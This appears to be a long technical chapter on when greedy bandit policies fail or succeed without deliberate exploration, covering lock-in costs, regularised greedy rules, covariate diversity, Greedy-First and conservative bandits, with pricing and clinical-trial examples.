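Suppose the true chance that a visitor buys at price p is 0.9 − 0.05p, for prices between $4 and $12. The best price is $9, at which 45% of visitors buy and the seller earns $4.05 per visitor. But after a few unlucky early sales, the seller estimates the chance as 1.2 − 0.1p, which makes $6 look best. Both formulas give a 60% chance of buying at $6, so sales at that price match the seller's forecast and don't reveal the error. The seller earns $3.60 per visitor, which is $45,000 less over 100,000 visitors than at $9.

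Sales at one price determine one point on the line but not its slope. Charging $7 for a while would show which line is right, since the true line predicts that 55% of visitors will buy and the false one 50%. With 2,000 visitors, the seller could tell the lines apart with about a 1% chance of error. If the steeper line had been right, this test would have cost $200.

Banihashem and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs about pricing show only that the chance of failure is above zero, and cover only policies that start with one or two observations. Those proofs establish that a seller should vary its prices, but not how much it could lose by keeping them fixed.

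### Putting a price on lock-in

For two arms, the expected loss from a greedy policy is

T × P(lock-in) × gap + transient cost.

The transient cost covers everything lost before the policy settles, including the warm-up. With more arms, the first term becomes a sum over the inferior arms.

A test is worth running if it lowers the first term by more than the number of successes it sacrifices. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 2%, the gap is 0.05, and a test would remove the risk but sacrifice 10 successes. The expected loss from lock-in is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 successes per decision, so the test is worth running only if the system will make more than 10,000 decisions. A system that will make 2,000 decisions should skip it, but over a million decisions, skipping it would lose an expected 1,000 successes to lock-in.

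Real tests reduce the risk of lock-in but don't remove it. In the table above, the chance of lock-in is 2.4% with a gap of 0.05 and 300 results per arm. Another 200 results per arm would lower it to about 0.6%, but would lose 10 successes because 200 people would get the worse arm. The break-even point is then roughly 11,000 decisions. If the test only halved a 2% risk, the break-even point would be 20,000.

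The operator doesn't know the gap in advance, but can plan for the one with the largest expected loss. This is a gap of about 0.32/√n, because larger gaps rarely cause lock-in and smaller ones lose few successes even when it happens. For success rates near 50%, the expected loss at that gap is about 0.07 × T/√n successes. With 100 results per arm and 10,000 decisions to come, a greedy policy therefore loses at most about 70 successes on average, whatever the gap is. Halving that loss takes four times as much warm-up data.

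The average loss of 70 successes combines very different runs. At the most damaging gap, about four runs in five lose almost nothing and the rest lose more than 300 successes each. An operator with one system in one hospital may reasonably accept more than the break-even loss from exploring to avoid the bad runs, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

### Regularised greedy policies

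Since a greedy policy goes wrong by giving up on arms too early, one remedy is to make it slower to give up. Zhou and colleagues do this by adding imaginary results to each arm. After S successes in N tries, an arm's score is

(S + α) / (N + β),

and the policy takes the arm with the highest score. Setting α and β to zero gives the ordinary greedy policy. Otherwise α must be at least p × β, where p is the best arm's success rate, so every arm starts with a score at least as high as the best arm deserves. The imaginary results count for less and less as real ones come in.

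Let m = α − pβ. For two arms, their approximate upper limit on expected regret simplifies to

½ × T × gap × e^(−2 × m × gap / (p(1 − p))) + m.

The first part is the loss from lock-in and the second is the transient loss. In the 60/50 example, raising m by 1 loses one more success and cuts the lock-in loss by more than half. With 10,000 decisions, the best m is about 7, which gives an expected loss of roughly 8.5 successes. Epsilon-greedy lost at least 50 in the same example, and testing each treatment on 200 people lost about 40. But this choice of m uses the true success rates, which an operator wouldn't know.

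Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested versions that estimate the success rates as they go and adjust α and β to match. They generated 100 problems with success rates drawn uniformly between 1% and 99%, and simulated each one 5,000 times. The table gives the average regret.

| Policy | Two arms, 1,200 decisions | Five arms, 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy | 42.5 | 132 |
| Epsilon-greedy (10% random) | 23.4 | 113 |
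| UCB | 21.4 | 114 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Best of the 13 existing methods tested | 4.8 | 19.3 |
| Regularised greedy, horizon unknown | 4.2 | 18.0 |
| Regularised greedy, horizon known | 4.1 | 17.2 |

Regularisation removes about nine-tenths of the ordinary greedy policy's regret. The regularised policy's advantage over Thompson sampling is smaller in absolute terms, about two more successes in 1,200 decisions with two arms. It is far quicker to compute than the policies closest to it in performance.

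These results cover only success-or-failure outcomes with fixed rates and no contexts. The analysis assumes fixed α and β, so only simulations support adjusting them over time. It also relies on an approximation that is most accurate when the arms have similar success rates and α is large. The advantage over the best existing method shrinks as arms are added. For any fixed α and β, lock-in remains possible and regret still grows linearly in the very long run. Mild optimism is similar in that it makes lock-in exponentially rarer without ruling it out.

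The name can also mislead an ethics committee. With α = 7 and β = 0, an arm with 3 successes in 8 tries scores 1.25, and one with 5 in 10 scores 1.2. The policy therefore gives the next patient the treatment that has worked 38% of the time instead of the one that has worked 50%. It makes no random draw, but the patient still gets the option that looks worse, so consent rules should treat it as exploration.

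### Why many good arms help

A greedy policy can do well without finding the best arm. If dozens of arms are nearly as good, the policy can abandon most of them after unlucky results and still settle on a good one.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for success-or-failure rewards, an arm with a true success rate of at least 90% has at least a 20% chance that its running average never falls to 80%. Suppose there are 200 arms with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that about 20 are above 90%. The chance that the running averages of all these high-rate arms fall to 80% or lower at some point is at most about 1.7%. Otherwise, at least one arm's average always stays above 80%, and the greedy policy can only settle on an arm with a true rate of at least 80%.

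The loss comes from the first pass, in which the policy tries every arm once. With 200 such arms, it loses about 100 successes compared with the best arm. Bayati and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a greedy policy's regret grows as the larger of K and T/K, where K is the number of arms and T is the number of decisions. These are equal when K is √T, or 100 arms for 10,000 decisions and 1,000 arms for a million. With at least √T arms, no algorithm can do better than regret of order √T. If there are more than √T arms, the policy should pick about √T of them at random and ignore the rest. For rewards other than success or failure, the proven guarantee is weaker and the best subset is larger, about T^(2/3) arms.

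UCB rules do badly on such menus because they keep retrying hundreds of arms to confirm their ranking. In simulations by Bayati and colleagues, the greedy policy on a random subset of the arms had the lowest regret of all the methods tested.

Their results assume that the arms' average rewards come from a distribution with plenty of arms near the top. Jedor and colleagues drop that assumption and prove a bound that depends on the number of near-best arms. If N arms are within ε of the best, the bound includes the term T × e^(−N × ε²/2), which accounts for the risk that all N look bad at some point. With ε at 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.61 for 100 near-best arms and 0.007 for 1,000. The bound is cautious, but it shows that the number of good arms matters, and that having many arms gives no protection if only one is good.

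The same paper compares worst-case guarantees when the arms are points on a continuous scale, such as prices, and rewards change smoothly along it. In one standard case, a greedy policy's guarantee is better than that of a leading exploring method up to about 12,000 decisions, and worse after that. The exploring method can take much longer to overtake the greedy policy in actual performance. In its simulations with 100,000 decisions, the greedy policy still had the lowest regret on all three reward curves tested.

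Another of their experiments used 2,000 arms, of which 64 succeeded 90% of the time and the others between 10% and 50%. Over 5,000 decisions, a greedy policy on a random subset of the arms beat every other method tested. Trying all 2,000 arms first would have used two-fifths of those decisions. But choosing the size of the subset required knowing roughly what share of the arms were good.

A news app with thousands of acceptable articles is in this favourable position, unlike a hospital choosing between two drugs. But the app still has to show each new article to someone before it has any results for it, so it needs a little warm-up exploration for every article it adds.

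Bayati and colleagues also tested policies that see a context before each decision, with contexts drawn from real data and simulated rewards. With 300 arms, the greedy policy on a random subset again did best. With only 8 arms, the ordinary greedy policy did much worse, especially when the context had two numbers instead of six. With so few arms, a greedy policy depends on differences between contexts to lead it to try different arms.

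## Check whether varied cases make exploration unnecessary

When different options look best for different people, a greedy policy can learn about every option without deliberate trials. Suppose drug A looks better for younger patients and drug B for older ones. Giving each patient the better-looking drug still produces results on both. Nobody takes a worse-looking drug for the benefit of later patients, so the main ethical objection to exploration does not arise. But if an unlucky run of results makes one drug look worse for everyone, the policy stops using that drug and learning about it, so the operator has to know whether the patients differ enough to prevent this.

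### The covariate diversity condition

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a precise condition for two arms. In their model, a vector X of d numbers describes each person, and each arm i has an unknown vector of weights βᵢ. The expected reward of arm i for that person is Xᵀβᵢ, the sum of the person's numbers, each multiplied by the arm's matching weight. The greedy policy estimates each arm's weights by least squares, using data from the people who received that arm.

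Write u for arm 1's estimated weights minus arm 2's. The policy chooses arm 1 when Xᵀu is positive, arm 2 when it is negative, and either at random when it is zero. Covariate diversity holds if there is a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} equals 1 for people who would receive arm 1 under these estimates and 0 for everyone else, so the expectation is a matrix that summarises the contexts of arm 1's recipients. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information these contexts provide about the combination of weights that is hardest to estimate. The condition also applies to −u, so it covers arm 2 as well. It means that, whatever the current estimates are, each arm keeps going to enough people, with varied enough characteristics, to estimate all its weights.

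The simplest case has two types of patient in equal numbers, coded X = +1 and X = −1. If u is positive, arm 1 goes to the +1 patients. They are half the patients and X² is 1 for each, so the expectation is ½ × 1 = ½. If u is negative, arm 1 goes to the −1 patients and the expectation is again ½. If u is zero, all patients are included and the expectation is 1. The condition therefore holds with λ₀ = ½.

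Suppose drug A works for 60% of +1 patients and 40% of −1 patients, drug B does the reverse, and the clinic already knows that each drug averages 50%. Relative to that average, A's weight is +0.1 and B's is −0.1. If one drug looks better for one type, the other drug must look better for the other type, so the greedy policy gives each drug to half of the patients. The next patient's type is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the policy collects the same data as a randomised trial with equal odds. By a rough calculation, its expected loss is about 3 successes in total, however many patients follow.

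But the clinic had to know each drug's average in advance, and it is usually trying to find that out. To estimate the average, the model needs an intercept, a constant that applies to everyone. Each context then becomes (1, X), and the condition fails. If u = (−1, 0), arm 1's estimated average is lower by 1 and the patient's type makes no difference to the comparison, so Xᵀu is −1 for every patient. Nobody receives arm 1, the matrix contains only zeros, and λ_min is 0. A gap of 1 is extreme for success rates, but u = (−0.2, 0.1) also gives arm 1 to nobody.

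Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition rules out intercepts. Even without an intercept, the condition fails if a characteristic is always positive, as age is, because a negative u then selects nobody. Subtracting the average age doesn't fix this, because it turns part of age's effect into an intercept. The condition must also hold when u is the true difference in weights, so each arm must be better for a substantial share of people. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the earlier example in which one treatment worked 60% of the time and the other 50%, whoever received them.

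### Why regret grows only logarithmically

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two arms and covariate diversity, a greedy policy's expected regret is at most a constant times log T. They also assume that no context vector is longer than some limit x_max, and that few people are close to the dividing line between the arms. Specifically, the share of people for whom the two expected rewards differ by at most κ, without being equal, is at most C₀ × κ for some constant C₀.

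1. The policy keeps choosing each arm. A group that makes up a share p of the population can contribute at most p × x_max² to the smallest eigenvalue. Covariate diversity puts that contribution at λ₀ or more, so each arm's share is at least λ₀/x_max². In the ±1 example this gives ½, which is exactly right.
2. Each arm's data stay varied. A thousand results would not be enough if they all came from nearly identical patients, because the model could not tell which characteristic mattered. Under the condition, the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's accumulated data is at least λ₀t/4 after t decisions, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as t grows.
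3. The estimates converge. The policy's earlier estimates determine whose results it sees, so the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply. But the noise in each new result still averages zero, whatever happened before, and that is enough to prove that the errors in the weights shrink roughly as 1/√t.
4. Regret falls. The policy chooses the wrong arm only for people whose expected rewards differ by less than the estimation error. At decision t, about one person in √t is that close to the line, and the mistake costs that person about 1/√t at most. The expected loss is therefore about 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T decisions gives log T.

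A known lower bound shows that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly in this setting. The result also holds for logistic regression and similar models. If many people are close to the dividing line, regret can grow as fast as √T, with or without exploration.

The bound is too loose to forecast the loss, because its main term is proportional to 1/λ₀² and its constants are very large. With two independent ±1 characteristics, a difference of 0.2 between the arms and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes more than 10 million decisions for the bound to fall below the loss from always choosing the wrong arm.

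### A third arm, or an intercept

When there are only two arms, the arm that looks worse for one group looks better for the opposite group, but a third arm may not look best for anyone. Suppose the clinic in the ±1 example adds a third drug and estimates weights of +0.2 for A, +0.05 for B and −0.1 for C. Every +1 patient gets A and every −1 patient gets C, so nobody gets B, although the patients are as varied as before. If B's true weight is +0.3, it would work for 80% of +1 patients, compared with 70% for A. The policy then loses about 500 successes over 10,000 patients, and because it never tries B, it collects no results that could correct the error.

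For more than two arms, or a model with an intercept, Bastani and colleagues prove only that a greedy policy achieves logarithmic regret with some probability. The guaranteed probability is higher when there is more warm-up data, less noise, or fewer arms, and when each useful arm is clearly best for a larger share of people. In the remaining runs regret can be linear, so average regret can be linear too. Their Greedy-First algorithm starts exploring if it detects this failure.

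How much variety an operator needs therefore depends on how wrong the early estimates could be. Suppose two drugs are equally good on average, but A's advantage over B ranges from −15 to +15 percentage points, depending on the patient. A greedy policy stops prescribing a drug if the early results underrate its average, relative to the other's, by more than 15 points. With success rates near 50%, the chance that the policy drops one of the drugs as soon as the warm-up ends is about 3% with 100 warm-up results per drug and 34% with 20. These figures assume the clinic already knows how the advantage varies between patients, so the real chances are probably higher.

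If the advantage ranged only from −5 to +5 points, the chance would be 48% even with 100 results per drug. But losing a drug would also matter less. If patients were spread evenly over the range, it would mean 1.25 fewer successes per 100 patients, compared with 3.75 fewer in the wider case.

### When small random differences are enough

Kannan and colleagues require much less variety. In their model, an adversary who has seen everything so far picks each round's contexts to make the policy fail. The model then adds a little normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in those contexts. This method, called smoothed analysis, tests whether an algorithm fails on a wide range of problems or only on finely tuned ones.

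In this model, each arm has its own context. For example, a news app might describe each article by its topic, length and match with the reader. If all the arms share the same weights, a result from one article is evidence about all the others. The greedy policy then needs no warm-up data, and with high probability its regret grows no faster than √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

If each arm has its own weights, as two unrelated drugs would, the policy can't learn about one arm from results on another, so it needs warm-up data on every arm. The amount depends on σ, the number of arms and the size of the weights, but not on the horizon. With reasonable starting estimates, an arm that is best for someone has a fair chance of also looking best, so the policy keeps using it. Kannan and colleagues show that without enough warm-up data, regret can grow linearly even on simple problems.

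Halving σ quadruples the bound, so very small differences between cases guarantee little. The differences must also be real, because rewards in the model depend on the contexts after the noise is added. Random errors in recording patients' blood pressure would therefore not count. An operator who deliberately added noise to the records would be choosing treatments partly at random.

In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues proved that when arms share weights, a greedy policy almost matches the best possible algorithm on every individual problem. This is stronger than Kannan and colleagues' bound, which covers only the worst case. The 2020 result assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution plus noise and that the policy updates in small batches, and it averages regret over a prior distribution for the weights.

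The proof shows that data from a greedy policy can simulate a run of any other algorithm. Suppose another algorithm would test an article with features (1, 1). The greedy policy has never shown that article, but it has results for articles with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because rewards are linear and the weights are shared, the sum of those two rewards has the same expected value as the untested article's reward. Combining enough varied results makes this estimate as precise as a real test, and noise in the contexts provides that variety.

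If simulating each of the rival's decisions takes Y greedy decisions, then after t decisions the greedy policy has at least as much information as the rival would have after t/Y, and it chooses at least as well. The simulation is used only in the proof. Y grows slowly with the horizon, but it can still matter. If it were 100, the guarantee would allow the greedy policy to lose up to 100 times as much as the rival.

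Raghavan and colleagues also prove that, with few arms and independent noise on each, a greedy policy's regret over T decisions grows no faster than T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the same noise affects every arm, no algorithm can do better than about √T in the worst case. For a million decisions, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000.

| Result | What the arms share | Variety required | Other requirements | Regret |
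|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Context | People on both sides of every possible dividing line | Two arms, few people close to the line | log T |
| Kannan and colleagues, shared weights | Weights | A little noise in every context | None | √T |
| Kannan and colleagues, separate weights | Nothing | A little noise in every context | Warm-up data on every arm | √T |
| Raghavan and colleagues | Weights | A little noise in every context | Updates in batches | Close to the best possible on each problem |

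A news app that scores every article with one formula may be able to rely on the results for shared weights, but a hospital comparing two unrelated drugs cannot, however varied its patients are. Under shared weights, the same arm can be best every time, which covariate diversity rules out.

All these proofs depend on linear rewards or something close to them. In a linear model, results from one group of people determine the predictions for everyone. Under the Lipschitz assumption described earlier, those results only loosely limit the predictions for people who are very different. Suppose a clinic gives drug B only to patients under 60 and knows that success rates change by at most 1 percentage point per year of age. If B works for 50% of 60-year-olds, it might work for anything between 35% and 65% of 75-year-olds. If a greedy policy estimates 45% for B at that age, and drug A works for 55%,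 the policy will never give B to a 75-year-old, and more results from A can't correct the estimate. Shifting patients' ages by a year or two would not help, because results at 61 or 62 still leave a wide range at 75.

If the true relationship bends at 65, a linear model that extends the trend from younger patients will lead the policy to make the wrong choice for older patients with high confidence. The policy will then collect no results on B that could reveal the bend.

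### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested how often a greedy policy works in practice. They turned 525 classification datasets, plus a few of other kinds, into bandit problems, in which the algorithm sees a case, picks a label, and learns only whether that label was right. They scored each method by its average error over the whole run, including mistakes made while learning.

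The table gives the greedy policy's statistically significant wins and losses on the 324 classification datasets not used for tuning. RegCB acts on optimistic estimates, much like a UCB rule. Cover-NU keeps several different policies and randomises among their choices. Bagging imitates Thompson sampling by training several models on resampled data.

| Rival method | Right = −1, wrong = 0 | Right = 0, wrong = 1 |
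|---|---|---|
| RegCB (optimistic version) | 8 wins, 16 losses | 5 wins, 69 losses |
| Cover-NU | 41 wins, 33 losses | 36 wins, 51 losses |
| Bagging (greedy version) | 65 wins, 16 losses | 72 wins, 39 losses |
| Epsilon-greedy (2% random) | 59 wins, 6 losses | 69 wins, 21 losses |

This study's tables do not support Bastani and colleagues, who cite it as finding that the greedy policy outperformed a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 datasets. The greedy policy won most often against a version of Cover that explores uniformly, with 159 significant wins out of 324. In most comparisons, the most common result was no significant difference, partly because about 70% of the datasets have 1,000 cases or fewer.

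The greedy policy still did very well for a method that never explores on purpose. With the first coding, it came a close second to RegCB overall and was among the best methods on datasets where an ordinary classifier makes few errors. But its results depend heavily on how the software codes right and wrong answers, which has nothing to do with the underlying problem. Even with the better coding, it did significantly worse than Cover-NU on 33 datasets, and an operator could not easily have known in advance which ones.

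Classification datasets probably make a greedy policy look better than it is. Of the 525 datasets, 404 have only two labels, so learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. A patient who does not recover on drug A provides no such evidence about drug B. A wrong label is also easy to detect because it earns no reward, whereas an inferior drug may work half the time, so its results look respectable. Finally, every label is normally right for some cases, but one treatment may be best for everyone.

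On the 89 held-out datasets with at least three possible actions, the greedy policy's net lead of 10 over Cover-NU became a deficit of 6. The greedy policy still beat epsilon-greedy more often than it lost, so two-action datasets do not explain all its success.

The experimental design also helps the greedy policy. Bietti and colleagues shuffled the cases and used datasets that do not change over time, so an arm that the policy had abandoned could not improve later. They also gave each method the best of nine learning rates on each dataset, chosen after the run, which a hospital cannot do. This choice helped every method, but it helps most when a method's main weakness is an occasional bad run.

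### Penalties that keep a policy random

Some systems that developers call greedy still explore because of how the software chooses actions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study policies with a penalty for differing from a reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers use it when training language models on human feedback, to keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one.

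The system estimates the reward R(x, a) of each action a in context x, then draws an action with probability proportional to

π_ref(a | x) × e^(η × R(x, a)),

where π_ref is the reference policy and η sets how far the system may depart from it. Wang and colleagues call this greedy because the formula uses the current estimates without a bonus for uncertainty. But with rewards between 0 and 1, every action keeps at least e^(−η) of its probability under the reference policy. When η is 1, an action that the reference policy chose half the time still has at least an 18% chance, however bad it looks.

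This constant supply of data leads to a regret bound that grows only as a power of log T, multiplied by η × e^(2η). Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy after subtracting the penalty. Suppose two treatments work 60% and 50% of the time, the reference policy splits patients equally, and η is 1. Even when both rates are known exactly, the policy with zero regret by this measure gives the worse treatment to 47.5% of patients. That results in 475 fewer successes per 10,000 patients than always giving the better treatment.

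Raising η to 30 reduces that share to about 5%, the same as epsilon-greedy with 10% random choices. But the factor e^(2η) is then about 10²⁶, which makes the guarantee useless. In a small simulation with three contexts and three actions, the greedy version had lower regret than a UCB-style method when η was small or moderate, and higher regret when η was large. The result therefore helps a developer who wants to stay close to a reference policy for other reasons, but offers little to a hospital that wants each patient to get the best treatment.

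### Randomness in model training

A training procedure can also explore by accident. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) examines early stopping, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise. Before each update, the software randomly splits its data into training and validation parts, then adds detail to the model only while this improves predictions on the validation part. A different split can therefore produce a different model and a different choice of action.

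The simplest case has two arms and no contexts. The model learns that one arm is better only if that arm does better in both parts of the data. Otherwise it treats the arms as equal and the policy picks at random. With plenty of data, the chance that a different arm does better in each part is close to the two-sided p-value of a test for a difference between the arms. Suppose each arm has 100 results, with success rates of 60% and 50%. The p-value is about 0.15, so the policy picks the worse-looking arm about 8% of the time. With 400 results each and the same rates, that falls to 0.2%. Thompson sampling gives similar probabilities, and in simulations of this case the two methods had almost the same regret.

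Li and colleagues then built a simulated marketing campaign from about 200,000 records of promotional emails, with 113 facts about each customer and 50 possible offers. When customers' preferences stayed the same, all the methods performed similarly, including a greedy policy without early stopping. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of customers. In a simpler version with only two facts per customer, the greedy policy without early stopping did badly. Early stopping helped considerably, and carefully tuned exploration did even better. When preferences changed partway through, models with early stopping adapted faster, and extra exploration added little.

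The theory covers only two arms. Every run also began with 1,000 offers chosen uniformly at random, which made up about 9% of all decisions in the version with stable preferences. The results therefore do not show that a policy can start without exploration.

The simulated campaign retrained its model once per 100 customers. If a clinic updated in batches like this and an unlucky split produced a poor model, it would affect every patient in that batch, not just an occasional one.

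### Agents that learn to explore from reward alone

An agent can also come to explore without being programmed to. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025), a language model with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. It always took the action with the highest predicted value. Each task lasted a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it, so information from early episodes could be useful in later ones.

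On these three-armed bandit problems, random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1. With an average of 30 episodes per task, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling and 0.50 for epsilon-greedy. Its score fell to 0.51 with an average of 10 episodes, 0.33 with 3, and 0.04 with 1, which was indistinguishable from random choice. It also fell to about zero when the agent could remember only the last 32 tokens of its record. The agent therefore needed both repeated episodes and enough memory to beat random choice in these tests.

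Rentschler and Roberts expected that the agent would also need training to value rewards in later episodes. On the bandit problems, it explored even without that training. They suggest that the model's predictions vary in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, but they have not established the mechanism. In small grid mazes, though, valuing later episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. Some maze runs never found the goal, and in others the agent wasted time walking into walls.

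The agent learned all this from training data in which actions were chosen uniformly at random, and the experimenters filled its memory with more random actions before each test. With real patients, someone would have had to bear the consequences of those actions. The results show that a developer cannot rule out exploration just because the code contains no exploration rule. However, the tasks were tiny, so the results do not show that deployed assistants behave this way.

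### Calling a policy greedy does not settle the ethical question

Several of these systems explore even though they are called greedy, as do the greedy policies that add imaginary results to each arm. A KL-regularised system chooses at random for each person, early stopping introduces randomness when it trains the model, and an agent with memory may give up an immediate reward because it has learned that the information leads to higher rewards later. Only the policies that rely on varied contexts always give each person the option that looks best.

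A reviewer can check for hidden randomness by repeatedly retraining the software on the same records and running it for the same person. If the recommendation changes, that person's treatment depends partly on chance. This may be harmless when the options are nearly equal, but the reviewer should find out how often the software picks one that looks clearly worse on the full data. An agent with memory needs a further test, because it may make the same exploratory choice every time. The reviewer can compare its choices with a separate prediction of which option is best for the person now, and ask the developer to explain any consistent difference.

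## Run a greedy policy with a check, or limit the exploration

Before launch, an operator rarely knows whether the people who arrive will differ enough for a greedy policy to keep learning. The operator can start with a greedy policy and check whether every arm still produces useful data, or explore from the start up to a fixed limit.

### Greedy-First

The Greedy-First algorithm, from Bastani and colleagues, takes the first approach.

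1. Run the greedy policy for an initial period of t₀ decisions. This should be much longer than the number of arms multiplied by the number of facts in each context. For a choice between three doses based on 93 facts about each patient, that product is 279.
2. After that, build a data matrix for each arm by adding up XXᵀ over everyone who has received it, where X is the person's context. Compute the matrix's smallest eigenvalue and update it after every decision.
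3. Compare the smallest eigenvalue of each arm with the threshold λ₀t/4, where t is the number of decisions so far and λ₀ is the constant from the covariate diversity condition.
4. If any arm is below the threshold, switch to an algorithm that explores, and use it for the rest of the horizon.

The smallest eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the least-studied direction. Suppose a clinic has two types of patient, coded +1 and −1, and its model includes an intercept. A drug's smallest eigenvalue is twice the number of results from the type that has received it less often. A drug with 290 results from one type and 10 from the other scores 20, while a drug with only 50 from each scores 100. The score depends on units, so the operator should first put all the facts on a common scale.

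The proof that a greedy policy's regret grows only logarithmically uses covariate diversity just to show that every arm's smallest eigenvalue keeps growing in proportion to t. The check measures that growth directly, so the operator doesn't have to assume covariate diversity. As long as the growth continues, the rest of the proof holds for any number of arms. If it stops, the exploring algorithm takes over and its own guarantee applies.

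An operator usually doesn't know λ₀. Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it by taking the lowest score of any arm at the end of the initial period and dividing it by 2t₀. If the result is zero, the algorithm switches at once.

### A small case

Suppose the clinic sets t₀ at 200 and has these results at the end of the initial period.

| Drug | Results from +1 patients | Results from −1 patients | Smallest eigenvalue |
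|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The estimate of λ₀ is 40/400 = 0.1, so the threshold is t/40. After 200 patients the threshold is 5, and both drugs pass easily. If drug B then starts to look worse for everyone, the policy stops using it. B's score stays at 40 while the threshold rises, reaching 40 at patient 1,600. If B's success rate is actually higher by 0.1, the clinic loses 140 successes between the last use of B and the alarm.

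With this estimate of λ₀, the formula always puts the alarm at 8 × t₀ if the policy abandons the lowest-scoring arm straight after the initial period. Doubling λ₀ would bring the alarm forward to patient 800 and reduce the loss to 60 successes, but it would also cause more false alarms.

A false alarm can occur even when the policy is right. If the policy gives A to every +1 patient and B to every −1 patient, B's score still stays at 40, because no more +1 patients receive it, and the switch comes at the same point. The score measures how much the clinic knows about B, not whether B would have been the better choice.

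The check can also miss an error. In the earlier example of a drug given only to patients under 60, those patients' ages may vary enough to produce a high score, so the alarm never goes off even if the linear model is wrong about older people.

### How it performed

Bastani and colleagues first tested Greedy-First on simulated problems with two arms, three facts per person and 10,000 decisions, running 1,000 problems in each of four settings. In the two settings with covariate diversity, Greedy-First never switched to exploring, and it matched the plain greedy policy, which had the lowest regret of all the methods. In the other two settings, an intercept removed the diversity, and the plain greedy policy did very badly on average. Greedy-First had the lowest regret there. It switched in only 69 runs in one setting and 139 in the other, so at least 86% of the runs in each involved no deliberate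 exploration, even though the condition that guarantees a greedy policy's success did not hold.

They then used four sets of health-related records, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right category and 0 otherwise. Each result is the average of 100 runs with the cases in random order.

| Records | Arms | Facts per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 2 | 14 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
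| Eye movements | 3 | 27 | Greedy and Greedy-First did best |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart monitoring) | 3 | 35 | Greedy got stuck; Greedy-First did best, closely followed by an algorithm that always explores |
| Warfarin doses | 3 | 93 | Greedy did best and Greedy-First came second |

In the warfarin data, a high dose was right for very few patients, and the greedy policy never gave it to anyone. Greedy-First detected that the high dose lacked data and started to explore, which led to more wrong doses over the available records than ignoring those few patients did. Bastani and colleagues expect the exploring methods to overtake the greedy policy with more patients. They also point out that the greedy policy would do badly if mistakes were more harmful for high-dose patients. The scoring treated every wrong dose alike, but too little of a blood thinner can leave a patient with a dangerous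 clot. The greedy policy's better score is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to withhold the right dose from a small group.

### When the alarm goes off, drop the arm or test it

An arm that is worse for everyone always triggers the switch eventually. To keep regret low, any good algorithm must use such an arm less and less often, so the arm's smallest eigenvalue grows too slowly to stay above a threshold that rises with every decision. The switch can therefore happen whether the policy was right or wrong to give up on the arm.

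Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker can then either drop the arm and continue with the greedy policy or start exploring. A person has to make that choice, because it depends on how many more people the system will serve and how a trial would affect them.

The number of results behind the poor average matters most. Suppose drug A is known to work 60% of the time, and drug B has worked in 4 of 10 patients. With no prior preference, there is about a 10% chance that B is better. With 10,000 patients to come, finding out which drug is better could gain up to about 60 successes on average, while another 100 trials of B would lose about 18. If B had instead worked in 40 of 100 patients, the chance that it is better would be below one in 10,000, and the clinic should drop it.

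Before dropping an arm, the person should also check whether it might be best for a group too small to affect the average, as the high dose of warfarin was. If the group can be identified, testing the arm only on its members exposes far fewer people to a possibly worse option than testing it on everyone, though those members then bear the whole burden.

### Explore within a budget

Some operators already have a trusted way of making the decision and mainly want to avoid doing much worse. *Conservative bandits* are algorithms that explore only while total reward stays above a set share of what that baseline would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced them with the example of a company that could not afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If m₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the allowance, the requirement after every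 decision t is

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × m₀ × t.

Suppose the baseline is 0.6 successes per person and the system may lose up to 5% of that. Over 1,000 people, the budget is 30 successes, which is enough for 50 exploratory actions if each might lose the full 0.6.

The system can't spend the whole budget on the first day. Each use of the baseline adds 0.03 successes to the budget, so the system needs 19 uses before it can run one trial of an arm that might never work. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB algorithm works as follows.

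1. Choose the arm that an ordinary UCB rule would choose.
2. Add up pessimistic estimates of the reward from every action so far, including the proposed one.
3. If the total meets the requirement, use the arm. Otherwise use the baseline and save for later.

Good results allow more trials within the same budget. Once the data show that the new arm works at least 40% of the time, each trial counts as a loss of 0.2 successes instead of 0.6, so a budget of 30 successes allows 150 trials. How soon this happens depends on the margin of error. For one new arm and a 5% risk of failure, the simplest margin in the paper would require about 1,200 results to bring the pessimistic estimate within 0.2 of the arm's average. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter formula for practical use.

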